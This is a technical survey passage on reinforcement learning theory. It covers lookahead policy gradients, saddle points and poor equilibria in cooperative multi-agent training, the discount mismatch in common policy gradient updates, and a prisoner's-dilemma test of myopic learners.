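Lookahead changes the update and leaves the reward as it is. *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (Koren, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) replaces $Q(s,a)$ in the gradient with the value of taking action $a$, following the best possible plan for $m$ steps, and then returning to the current policy. At $m = 0$ this is the ordinary gradient. A policy is stationary under the new update if, in every state it visits, this search finds no improvement on the policy. Deeper searches find more improvements, so the set of stationary policies shrinks as $m$ grows. Optimal policies remain in the set at every depth,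 and with unlimited depth they are the only ones left.

Koren and colleagues illustrate this with a ladder of five states. The agent starts in the first state with a policy of always moving left, and the only reward is for moving right in the last state. The ordinary gradient is zero, and the agent stays stuck with lookahead depths up to 3. At depth 4, the search reaches the reward and training finds the optimal policy. By the same reasoning, an agent at the start of the 600-step chain would need a search about 600 steps deep. The search also requires a model of the environment, which an ordinary policy gradient does not need.

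With lookahead, the return can fall during training because the update is no longer the gradient of the objective. In another example from the paper, the agent has to pass through a state where one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a penalty of 10. Episodes start in all states equally often, and the initial policy would choose the action that leads to the penalty. With the ordinary gradient, the agent learns to avoid that state until it has learned the right action there, and its return never drops. With the lookahead update, the agent learns to go toward that state from the beginning, so its return drops for a few iterations, but it reaches the optimal policy much earlier.

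## Two cooperating agents: a saddle point and a true local optimum

With exact gradients, a single agent making one choice eventually settles on the best action. This guarantee fails when two agents share the choice. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small game in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Two agents independently pick action a or b. Both receive 2 if they both pick a, 1 if they both pick b, and 0 if their picks differ. Their payoffs are identical and there is only one state, so neither conflicting interests nor poor coverage of the states can cause the failure.

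With $p$ and $q$ the two agents' probabilities of picking a, the expected payoff is

$$J = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq$$

and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 3q - 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 3p - 1$$

Each agent's slope depends only on what its partner does. Picking a more often raises the payoff if the partner picks a more than a third of the time, and lowers it if the partner picks a less than a third of the time. Both slopes are zero only at $p = q = 1/3$, where the payoff is 2/3. If $u = p - 1/3$ and $v = q - 1/3$, then $J = 2/3 + 3uv$ exactly. The point is a saddle because the payoff rises when both probabilities move away from 1/3 in the same direction and falls when they move in opposite directions.

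The other resting points are two corners of the square of possible policies. Suppose training adjusts $p$ and $q$ directly and clips them to stay between 0 and 1. At $(1,1)$ both slopes are $+2$, so clipping holds $p$ and $q$ at 1, and the payoff is 2. At $(0,0)$ both slopes are $-1$, so clipping holds them at 0, and the payoff is 1. No small change improves on $(0,0)$, even if both agents make it together. If both raise their probability of a to $x$, the payoff is $1 - 2x + 3x^2$, which is below 1 for every $x$ between 0 and 2/3.

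With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies $u + v$ by 1.3 and $u - v$ by 0.7. The difference between the agents dies out while their joint distance from the saddle grows, and the line $p + q = 2/3$ separates the two basins. Here is one run from each side of it, with starting points that differ by only 0.05 in $q$:

| Step | $p$, $q$ (start below the line) | Payoff | $p$, $q$ (start above the line) | Payoff |
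|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.35, 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.44, 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.57, 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |

Both runs first move toward the saddle, and at step 5 their payoffs are almost the same. The payoff then improves in both, so someone who saw only the first run's payoff would have no hint that a better policy exists.

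### Why training almost never ends at the saddle

Only starting points exactly on the line lead to the saddle, and a random start has probability zero of lying on it because a line has no area. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved a general version of this for *strict* saddles. For a learner that maximises, these are stationary points where the objective curves upward in at least one direction. From a random start, gradient steps converge to a given strict saddle with probability zero, provided the step size is below $1/L$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes.

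Near the saddle, each step amplifies any displacement in the upward-curving direction, so the points that fail to get away form a surface with zero volume. A distant starting point converges to the saddle only if some number of steps puts it on that surface. Short gradient steps are smooth and reversible, so the set of points that land on the surface after $k$ steps also has zero volume, as does the union of these sets over all $k$. The proof limits the step size because larger steps may not be reversible. In the game, where $L$ is 3, a step size of exactly 1/3 changes the factor 0.7 to 0, so one step maps the whole plane onto a line and cannot be reversed.

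Later work has relaxed most of the conditions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers saddles that form continuous ranges. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) proves that gradient descent with noisy gradients avoids strict saddles with probability one. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) proves the same for updates that change one randomly chosen parameter at a time, much as if the two agents took turns. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) extends the result to step sizes that the algorithm picks as it goes, but gives an example in which a badly chosen trial step carries a large set of starting points onto a strict saddle.

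*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019) shows that modified policy gradient methods reach points with almost no slope and almost no upward curvature. If all saddles are strict, a point with exactly zero slope and no upward curvature is a local maximum. *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (2020) bounds how much experience it takes to reach the approximate points.

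The level spot on the road in the introduction is a non-strict saddle and can trap training because it has no curvature. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) rules out such trapping for some non-strict saddles, but it cannot for all of them.

### Avoiding the saddle does not select the better attractor

None of these theorems favours $(1,1)$ over $(0,0)$, since both are local maxima. In the game, the basin of $(0,0)$ is a triangle with area 2/9, so a uniformly random start ends at the worse policy 22% of the time.

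That share depends on the update rule. Under the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary biology, $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)(3q-1)$, and the border between the basins becomes a curve. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, calculated the areas on either side of such a curve for the Stag Hunt game as 0.7364 and 0.2636. The same calculation gives the same areas here, and the smaller one is the basin of $(0,0)$. For softmax policies, the factor $p(1-p)$ is squared and the worse policy's share rises to about 30%. All three rules have the same attractors and the same saddle.

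The better outcome does not always have the larger basin. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets little or nothing. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, started ordinary policy gradients from a 21-by-21 grid of policies, and only 27.0% of the starts led to cooperation. They then added terms to each agent's update, most importantly one that accounts for how the agent's current policy affects its partner's future learning. This raised the share to 42.6%, which is still less than half. The most important term generally does not vanish where the ordinary gradient does, so it also moves the stationary point. They therefore switch it off once training is inside the cooperative basin.

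### Why separate policies lose the guarantee

A single central policy assigns a probability to each of the four joint actions. Its expected payoff is $2x_{aa} + x_{bb}$, which is linear, so the problem is an ordinary bandit with four actions. From "always (b,b)", the central policy can shift a probability of 0.01 straight to (a,a) and gain 0.01. Two separate policies cannot make that shift, because if each agent raises its probability of a from 0 to 0.01, (a,a) gets a probability of only 0.0001, while the mismatched pairs get 0.0198. The loss is proportional to the size of the change and the gain to its square, so only the loss appears in the gradient at $(0,0)$.

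Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000) proved in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that agents that share a reward and learn separately make exactly the same updates as a central learner that adjusts the same set of separate policies. Better communication between the learners would therefore not help. The problem arises because the agents must randomise independently.

Some of the single-agent theory still applies, because each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with gradient domination, if all the others keep their policies fixed. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) uses this to prove that, when every state gets visited and the parameters are the probabilities themselves, the stationary points are exactly the *Nash equilibria*: joint policies that no agent can improve by changing its own policy alone. The corners $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and the saddle are all Nash equilibria.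 The paper also proves that, with shared rewards, *strict* equilibria, where any agent that deviates alone does worse, are strict local maxima, and that equilibria in which every action has positive probability are saddles unless the objective is constant.

It also gives a lower bound on the size of a strict equilibrium's basin, and this bound is larger when agents lose more by deviating. For $(0,0)$ in this game, the bound covers only probabilities below about 0.004, but the actual basin extends to 1/3 when both agents have the same probability.

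Training may fail to settle at an equilibrium that is not strict. In another game that Peshkin and colleagues tested, the first agent chooses between a safe branch with a reward of 5 and a risky one where the two agents get 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. If the second agent picks more or less at random, the first does best to stay on the safe branch. This equilibrium is not strict, because the second agent's policy then makes no difference. Softmax training moved toward it but never reached it, because the first agent still took the risky branch now and then, and this pushed the second agent toward a definite action. All ten runs ended with a reward close to 10. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) similarly find that some of the bad equilibria behind the standard worst-case bounds for traffic congestion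 games are strict saddles that learners almost never reach.

Training a central policy would avoid the problem, but the policy's size grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each need 50 action probabilities per state if they have separate policies, and 9,765,625 if a central policy chooses their joint action.

### A counterexample on a network

The one-state game does not quite fit the setting that Zhang and colleagues study, in which each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, and agents affect each other only through the states of their neighbours. The measure of success there is the average reward per step in the long run, with no discounting. They therefore construct a second counterexample that meets all these conditions. Each of two agents moves between three states:

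| Agent's situation | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| In A, picks a | 0 | B with probability 0.99, otherwise A |
| In A, picks b | 1 | A with probability 0.99, otherwise B |
| In B, partner also in B | 0 | C with probability 0.9, otherwise A |
| In B, partner elsewhere | 0 | B with probability 0.9, otherwise A |
| In C | 10 | A with probability 0.9, otherwise C |

Only the choice in A matters. If both agents always pick a there, they often meet in B and together earn about 6.18 per step, compared with about 1.87 if both always pick b. But when both always pick b, raising either agent's probability of picking a lowers the average reward, with a slope of about −4.69, because an agent that leaves A without its partner gives up a steady reward of 1 and then mostly waits in B for a partner who seldom comes.

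Zhang and colleagues prove that softmax training with exact gradients and very small steps converges to the worse policy from any nearby starting point. The slopes vary continuously, so both remain negative as long as both probabilities are below some small $\delta$. A softmax update multiplies each slope by positive factors, which preserves its sign, so both probabilities keep falling and stay below $\delta$. A falling probability must approach some limit. If that limit were above zero, the updates would not shrink to zero, and the gap between the agent's two softmax parameters would widen forever, which would force the probability to zero. The limit must therefore be zero, so both agents converge to always picking b.

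Every softmax policy here visits every joint state, which for a single agent would make all stationary points optimal. So this failure, unlike the one in the hall with two doors, is not caused by states that the policy doesn't reach.

The proof gives no value for $\delta$, but the trap is small, at least for agents with equal probabilities of picking a. Solving the chain for that case shows that the average reward falls from 1.87 to about 1.80 at a probability of 0.02, then rises to 1.89 at 0.05 and 4.48 at 0.5. Two agents that each start with a probability of 0.5 would therefore learn the better policy. The example disproves a general guarantee, but it is weak evidence that training gets stuck from ordinary starting points.

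The paper's other example, about agents that cannot see the whole state, is an even weaker prediction about training. An agent that picks each of two actions half the time has zero gradient and an average reward of 2/3, although it could get 10/13 by picking one of them a quarter of the time. But the half-and-half policy is a minimum, and gradient ascent from any other policy moves away from it.

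### A strong entropy bonus

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose an entropy bonus that gives each state a fixed weight, regardless of how often the policy visits it. Entropy curves downward everywhere as a function of the action probabilities, so a large enough bonus outweighs any upward curvature in the reward, and the sum of the two has a single maximum. They prove that training then converges to that maximum, up to errors from sampling and from each agent's limited view of the network, as long as no action's probability gets too close to zero.

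The entropy bonus lowers the payoff in the one-state game. The curvature condition requires a bonus weight above 0.75, and at that weight training ends with both agents picking action a about 91% of the time, for a payoff of 1.66. At a weight of 1.5 the payoff is 0.98, slightly worse than at the bad attractor. A weight of 1/3 would remove the bad attractor and leave a payoff of 1.99, but the general proof does not cover it. Zhang and colleagues call the bonus a remedy "rather than a universal fix" because their guarantee holds only when the entropy term is strong.

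## The common discounted update, which need not follow any objective

In most of the cases so far, training followed the gradient of a stated objective, and the problems came from the points where that gradient is zero. Much reinforcement learning software instead uses an update that only resembles the gradient.

The policy gradient theorem discounts in two places. The inner discount is part of $Q(s,a)$ and shrinks each reward according to how long after the action it arrives. The outer discount, $\gamma^t$, shrinks the whole contribution of an action according to how late in the episode the agent takes it. The common update keeps the inner discount and drops the outer one:

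$$\underbrace{\nabla J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]}_{\text{theorem}} \qquad \underbrace{F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]}_{\text{common update}}$$

Here $J_\gamma$ is the discounted return, and $J_1$ below is the undiscounted one. The two expressions agree if $\gamma = 1$ or if every episode has a single step.

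One practical reason for dropping the factor is that researchers usually judge a trained agent by its undiscounted return, as Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*. In their simulated robot tasks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, while the usual discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. With the outer discount in place, the second half of such an episode would get less than 1% of the total weight. An alternative is to raise $\gamma$ to 0.999 in both places, but performance generally got worse when Tang and colleagues raised it. They suspect that estimates of more distant rewards are too noisy.

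### A field with no function behind it

Whether $F$ is the gradient of some other objective was an open question for several years. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2020) proved that it need not be the gradient of any function.

Their proof uses a standard test. If $F$ were the gradient of a smooth function $f$ of two parameters, the slope of $F_1$ in $\theta_2$ would equal the slope of $F_2$ in $\theta_1$, because both would be the same second derivative of $f$, taken in a different order.

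The example has two decisions. The agent first either continues, with probability $p$, or ends the episode. If it continues, it either claims a reward of 1, with probability $q$, or ends with nothing. Each probability has its own parameter, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_1})$ and $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_2})$. At the first decision the reward is one step away, so continuing is worth $\gamma q$. At the second, claiming is worth 1, and the agent gets there with probability $p$. The common update is therefore

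$$F_1 = \gamma\, q\, p(1-p) \qquad\qquad F_2 = p\, q(1-q)$$

The correct gradient of the discounted return, $\gamma p q$, has the factor $\gamma$ in both components. In $F$ it is missing from the second, and the mixed derivatives come apart:

$$\frac{\partial F_2}{\partial \theta_1} - \frac{\partial F_1}{\partial \theta_2} = (1-\gamma)\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

This is positive at every parameter value when $\gamma < 1$, so no function has $F$ as its gradient, even in a small region.

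Integrating $F$ around a closed loop also shows that it is not the gradient of any function. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and starting from $p = q = 0.2$, raising $p$ to 0.8 contributes 0.108 to the integral, and then raising $q$ to 0.8 contributes 0.48. Lowering $p$ back to 0.2 contributes $-0.432$, and lowering $q$ back to 0.2 contributes $-0.12$. The total is 0.036, whereas a gradient would give zero.

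The defect does no harm in this example, because both components of $F$ are always positive and training therefore pushes $p$ and $q$ toward 1, the best policy under either objective. $F$ is the gradient of the undiscounted return $pq$ with its first component multiplied by $\gamma$, and small steps along it always raise that return. Nota and Thomas also mention temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating values. Its expected update is not generally a gradient either, but under standard conditions it converges to a useful answer when the estimate is linear in its parameters. Whether $F$ is a gradient therefore matters less than where training with it ends up.

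### Training toward the worst policy

Nota and Thomas answer that question with a second example. The agent makes two decisions that matter in every episode, and a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability $p$ of choosing action 1 in both. The discount factor is 0.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the first decision | +1 | −1 |
| Reward at the second decision | −2 | +2 |
| Reward one step after the second decision | +100 | −100 |

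With $\gamma = 0$ the discounted return is the first reward, which averages $2p - 1$. The second decision adds a total of 98 or −98, so the undiscounted return averages $198p - 99$. Both averages are highest when the agent always chooses action 1 and lowest when it never does.

Now for the common update. At $\gamma = 0$, $Q$ contains only the immediate reward. At the first decision action 1 is better by 2, which contributes $2p(1-p)$. At the second it is worse by 4, which contributes $-4p(1-p)$. The sum is

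$$F = -2p(1-p)$$

This is negative for every finite $\theta$, so training lowers $\theta$ without bound from every starting point. As it does, $p$ approaches 0 and the two returns approach −1 and −99, the lowest any policy can get. With a step size of 0.1, a policy that starts at $p = 0.99$ with an undiscounted return of about 97 falls to $p = 0.01$ and a return of about −97 in roughly 1,080 steps.

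The correct gradients are $2p(1-p)$ for the discounted return and $198p(1-p)$ for the undiscounted one. What separates $F$ from the second of these is the distribution term, here the effect of the policy on which states the agent visits. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the general formula. By the definition of $V$, the expected reward at step $t$ equals the expected value of $V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Over a whole episode, each $V$ after the first therefore appears once with weight 1 and once with weight $-\gamma$, and the undiscounted return is

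$$J_1 = \sum_s w(s)\,V(s), \qquad w(s) = \Pr(s_0 = s) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\Pr(s_t = s)$$

The product rule splits its gradient in two:

$$\nabla J_1 = \underbrace{\sum_s w(s)\,\nabla V(s)}_{=\,F} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_s V(s)\,\nabla w(s)}_{\text{distribution term}}$$

Nota and Thomas prove as a lemma that the first sum equals $F$. The gradient $\nabla V(s)$ already contains the contributions of all later decisions, discounted by their distance from $s$, and the weights in $w$ give every decision a total weight of one. So the common update is a fixed-data gradient of the undiscounted return, with the visited states as the data.

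In the example, the second decision leads to a state worth +100 or to one worth −100. Raising $\theta$ makes the good state more likely at the rate $p(1-p)$ and the bad one less likely at the same rate. The distribution term is therefore $200p(1-p)$, and adding its coefficient to $-2$ gives $198$.

The policy is bad by both measures only because the missing term is combined with a parameter that the two decisions share. If each decision had its own parameter, the common update would teach the agent to choose action 1 first and action 2 second, for a discounted return of 1, the best possible, and an undiscounted return of −97. A low undiscounted return is the usual result of short-sightedness. Nota and Thomas give a separate example, in which an agent with $\gamma = 1/2$ learns to take a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 two steps later. When the decisions share a parameter, the larger pull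 from the second decision overrides the first, so the discounted return is low too. Sharing of this kind is normal in neural networks, and it also happens whenever an agent cannot tell two situations apart.

The worst-policy result also does not depend on the lack of an objective. With a single parameter, every continuous update field is the derivative of some function. Here $F$ is the derivative of $-2p$, so training does follow an objective, though an undesirable one.

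With these rewards, the general update is $(200\gamma - 2)\,p(1-p)$, so any discount factor above 0.01 sends the agent the right way. Nota and Thomas say that longer problems produce the same failure at 0.99, and a simple calculation confirms this. If 100 steps separate the two decisions and the reward of ±100 arrives 500 steps after the second, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ the second decision contributes about $-2.69\,p(1-p)$, which outweighs the $2p(1-p)$ from the first. Training again drives $p$ to 0, which is the worst policy by both measures among those the single parameter allows. The failure needs a large consequence far beyond the discounting horizon.

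A milder displacement is probably more typical. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for acting at a first stop, which also takes it to a second stop, where the same action gives a reward of $-1$. If it does not act, the episode ends. With a shared probability $p$ of acting, the discounted return is $p(1 - \gamma p)$, and the common update is $p(1-p)\,(1 - p - \gamma p)$. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the discounted return is highest at $p = 0.625$ and the undiscounted return at $p = 0.5$, while the common update settles between them, at about $p = 0.556$.

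Problems other than the missing discount can also move the stationary point away from the optimum. In a control problem from *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), the expected update of a controller with one adjustable parameter is zero at 24.79, although the best setting is 1.649. This happens because the learned value estimate does not use the full state. When it does, training follows the true gradient and is stationary at the optimum.

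### How far the result reaches

Nota and Thomas reviewed all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, and the papers that introduced them. All eight algorithms, including PPO (proximal policy optimization), probably the best-known method of this kind, omit the explicit outer discount, and only one of the papers mentions this. The A3C and ACKTR papers wrongly present the uncorrected expression as the gradient of the discounted return. The SAC paper says such updates optimise the average reward, but the work it cites supports this only under certain conditions. Nota and Thomas judge the claims in three other papers to be misleading.

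This does not mean that all eight algorithms follow $F$, as the 2026 revision makes clear. The theorem covers the expected update, summed over episodes that the current policy generates, with exact action values. It does not cover methods that rescale the gradient, add an entropy bonus or learn from stored data of earlier policies, and several of the eight do at least one of these. PPO improves a surrogate objective on each batch, and that surrogate has a gradient while the batch stays fixed, but the theorem concerns updates whose data change with the policy. Even within its scope, the theorem shows only that an objective can fail to exist, and in some problems $F$ is the gradient of one.

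The review therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title may suggest. For most of the popular algorithms, the stated objective does not justify the update, but the worst-policy example concerns a simplified version of them.

### An approximation to two objectives

Nota's 2022 paper partly defends the update. Because the distribution term contains the factor $1-\gamma$, its size is at most a constant times $1-\gamma$, so the common update is close to the gradient of the undiscounted return when $\gamma$ is near 1. Tang and colleagues had already described the update as a partial gradient of that return, on the condition that episodes end because the agent reaches a final state. If an outside time limit ends them, the description holds only when the agent's state includes the clock.

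Nota then lets $\gamma$ rise during training, at least as fast as the step size falls. For example, the step sizes could be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with discount factors of 0, 1/2, 2/3 and so on. The error shrinks along with the steps, and a standard theorem on gradient methods with errors guarantees that the gradient of the undiscounted return goes to zero. Nota's conclusion describes this as convergence to the optimal policy, but the theorem gives only stationary points, which have the same weaknesses as in the earlier cases. The theorem also requires a smoothness condition that, as Nota notes, neural networks rarely satisfy, and practitioners normally keep $\gamma$ fixed instead of raising it.

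Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, keep $\gamma$ fixed and compare the update with the gradient of the discounted return. They describe the problem as one of sampling. An on-policy method learns from data produced by its current policy. Many implementations store the visited states in a buffer and sample from it uniformly, so a state from step 500 is as likely to be drawn as one from step 0, whereas the theorem uses a distribution that favours early states.

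If every state has its own parameters, this mismatch does not change where training ends. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2021) proves that policy updates with exact values reach the optimal policy for any weighting of the states, provided that each state's weights, multiplied by the step sizes, sum to infinity over training. This holds because a state's weight affects only how fast the policy improves there. The direction of improvement depends on the advantages of the actions in that state, and an improvement in one state never lowers the value of another. Wang and colleagues show that the common update meets the condition if episodes can start in every state or, in tasks without episodes, if every policy keeps returning to every state.

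They also work out which update is faster in the end. For softmax policies with a unique best action in each state, the shortfall of either update eventually shrinks like a constant divided by the number of steps. The ratio of the two constants, common update over correct update, is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_s \frac{d^*_\gamma(s)}{d^*(s)}$$

where $d^*_\gamma$ and $d^*$ are the discounted and undiscounted shares of time that the optimal policy spends in each state. Suppose there are two states, with discounted shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and undiscounted shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio is 0.92, so the common update is slightly faster. If the shares are the other way round, the ratio is 1.375 and it is slower. The uncorrected update helps when it spreads its attention more evenly over the states.

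When states share parameters, Wang and colleagues give only bounds. If every episode ends within $m$ steps, the differences between the two distributions, summed over all states, total at most about $2m(1-\gamma)$. The difference between the two update directions is also at most proportional to $1-\gamma$. They use this bound to prove that training keeps returning to policies where the correct gradient is no larger than about the difference between the update directions.

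These bounds are mostly uninformative in ordinary practice. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the first bound is informative only for episodes shorter than 100 steps. For the 1,000-step robot tasks, it is 20. The true mismatch in those tasks can also be large, about 1.34 if each step of the episode has its own state. More data does not reduce it. *A Unified Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2026) derives error bounds for a related family of methods, and the mismatch is the only part of the remaining error that does not shrink as each batch of data grows longer.

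### Why the update works in practice

None of these guarantees covers all of the usual setting, which combines a fixed discount factor, parameters shared across states, and episodes much longer than the discounting horizon. Laroche and Tachet des Combes acknowledge that their updates also fail on the worst-policy example when states share parameters. They conjecture that neural networks are expressive enough to avoid the problem, but do not prove it.

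Leaving out the outer discount may be more than an oversight by programmers, since putting it back often lowers performance. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) compared PPO with and without the correction on two simulated robots, using several discount factors, for 12 tasks in all. The uncorrected version achieved a better discounted return in 8 of the 12, although the corrected version is the one that is supposed to maximise it.

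Their explanation is that late steps help to train the network's shared layers, which the agent also uses early in the episode. To test this, they built a third version with two outputs on top of the same layers. One output controls the robot and learns with the outer discount. The other learns with the remaining weight, $1-\gamma^t$, and never controls the robot, so the extra weight on late steps can affect behaviour only through the shared layers. This version did better than the corrected one in all 8 tasks where the correction had hurt, though the gain was unclear in some. It roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of the 8.

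Zhang and colleagues then reversed the sign of the rewards late in the episode, once $\gamma^t$ falls below 0.05. At a discount factor of 0.95, that is after 59 steps. The reversed rewards hardly affect the discounted return, but they make the late steps a poor guide to the early ones. With this change, the corrected version beat ordinary PPO by a large margin in 10 of the 12 tasks, and the version with two outputs did about as well as the corrected one. This is good evidence that the common update benefits when the right behaviour stays much the same throughout an episode, as it does in robot running but not in the worst-policy example, where the same action is good at first and then looks bad.

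Results elsewhere are mixed. Wang and colleagues trained small networks on two grid worlds and a swinging two-link arm. At the lower discount factors, the common update could learn faster than the corrected one, but in some settings the corrected update improved faster at first. The difference generally faded as $\gamma$ approached 1. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) reports that sampling states uniformly slowed training on a one-dimensional control problem, but training still converged.

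Better use of late data can explain why the common update often learns faster, but not why the shared parameters so rarely lead the policy toward a bad limit, or how to tell in advance whether a new task is safe. In their 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas still list why the update works well in practice as an open question.

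## A learner that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own last move

In the worst-policy example, the update left out how the policy affects later situations, and training failed by every measure. Sometimes designers want to leave that effect out, for example to keep a recommender from learning to drive users away. Krueger and colleagues built a small test of whether a learning algorithm ignores such effects.

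The test is a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game, two players each cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Here there is only one player, and its opponent is its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

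The state of the environment is the agent's previous action, which it cannot observe. The agent's policy is therefore just a probability $p$ of defecting, given by $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the only parameter.

### The slope with the past held fixed

All four rewards follow one rule: defecting adds 1/2 to the present reward and takes 1 off the next. If the agent defects with probability $p_t$ now and defected with probability $p_{t-1}$ a step ago, its expected reward is

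$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \tfrac12\,p_t - p_{t-1}$$

The fixed-data gradient is the slope in $p_t$ with the past held fixed, which is $+1/2$. The distribution term is the slope in $p_{t-1}$, which is $-1$. An agent that keeps the same $p$ throughout earns $-p/2$ per step in the long run, so the full gradient is $-1/2$, equal in size to the fixed-data gradient but opposite in sign.

A myopic gradient learner follows the first. Its expected change in $\theta$ is $\tfrac12 p(1-p)$, which is positive everywhere, so $p$ approaches 1. The agent then earns $-1/2$ per step, the worst possible long-run average, although always cooperating would earn 0. It has learned the best policy under the myopic objective. Krueger and colleagues count this as passing the test, because the incentive to cooperate with one's future self has stayed hidden.

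If the learner also gets credit for later rewards, with discount factor $\gamma$, the expected change becomes $(\tfrac12 - \gamma)\,p(1-p)$, because an action affects only two rewards. The learner learns to defect when $\gamma < 1/2$ and to cooperate when $\gamma > 1/2$. At $\gamma = 1/2$, the expected update is zero for every policy.

Krueger and colleagues also vary how much immediate reward the learner gives up by cooperating. If this amount is $c$ instead of 1/2, the slope with the past fixed is $c$ and the full slope is $c - 1$. Short-term and long-term incentives therefore conflict only when $c$ is between 0 and 1, because above 1 defecting is also better in the long run. Krueger and colleagues, however, describe the incentives as opposed whenever $c$ is positive.

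In their experiments, the baseline learner used REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero and learning rates between 0.01 and 1. It almost always learned to defect, as the derivation predicts. (Adding a procedure that selects among many such learners changed this.)

REINFORCE passes because the previous action doesn't change the expected update. The reward that multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$ depends partly on the previous action, but given $\theta$, the agent draws its new action independently of the old one, and $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over that draw. The previous action therefore only adds noise to the update.

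### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperates

Q-learning has no such protection. A Q-learner estimates the value of each action and usually takes the *greedy* action, the one with the highest estimate. With a discount factor of zero and nothing to observe, it keeps only two estimates. $Q(C)$ is the average reward the agent has received when cooperating, and $Q(D)$ is the average when defecting. The agents in this experiment chose at random one time in ten and were otherwise greedy, a rule called $\epsilon$-greedy with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

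In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, with both estimates, $Q(C)$ and $Q(D)$, near −0.07. In the other 20, it learned to defect, with $Q(D)$ near −0.45 and $Q(C)$ near −0.92.

Krueger and colleagues started each agent in these runs with one artificial memory, of defecting after a defection and receiving −1/2, and set the first state to "cooperated". Without this kind of start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that myopic Q-learning can cooperate, but one run in three is not an estimate of how often it would do so from an ordinary start. Cooperation persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they have not proved that it lasts forever.

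To see what keeps cooperation going, suppose first that the greedy action never changed. The agent would take it 95% of the time, since half of its random choices would land on it too, and the estimates would approach these values:

| Greedy action | $p$ | $Q(C)$ approaches $-p$ | $Q(D)$ approaches $\tfrac12 - p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defect | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.45 |

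Defecting is better by 1/2 in both rows. A defecting agent's estimates therefore favour continuing to defect, and they are close to the estimates in the experiment. A cooperating agent cannot settle on cooperating, because its estimates would eventually favour defecting.

Instead, the agent cycles between cooperating and defecting. A random defection after a cooperative move earns 1/2 and raises $Q(D)$. If $Q(D)$ rises above $Q(C)$, defecting becomes the greedy action, but each further defection earns −1/2 and lowers $Q(D)$ again. $Q(C)$ barely changes because the agent rarely cooperates then. After a few steps, $Q(C)$ is higher again. The cycle breaks if $Q(C)$ drops well below −0.45, since $Q(D)$ then tends to level off above $Q(C)$, so the agent keeps defecting.

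The estimate of −0.07 implies that the agent's actions cluster strongly. If both averages are −0.07, so is the overall average reward. Since that equals $-p/2$, the agent defects about 14% of the time, which agrees with the cooperation rates of 80–90% that Krueger and colleagues report for individual runs. $Q(C)$ is minus the share of cooperative moves that come right after a defection, so that share is 7%. $Q(D)$ is 1/2 minus the share of defections that come right after another defection, so that share is 57%. If successive actions were independent, both shares would be 14%, and the average reward for defecting would be higher by 1/2.

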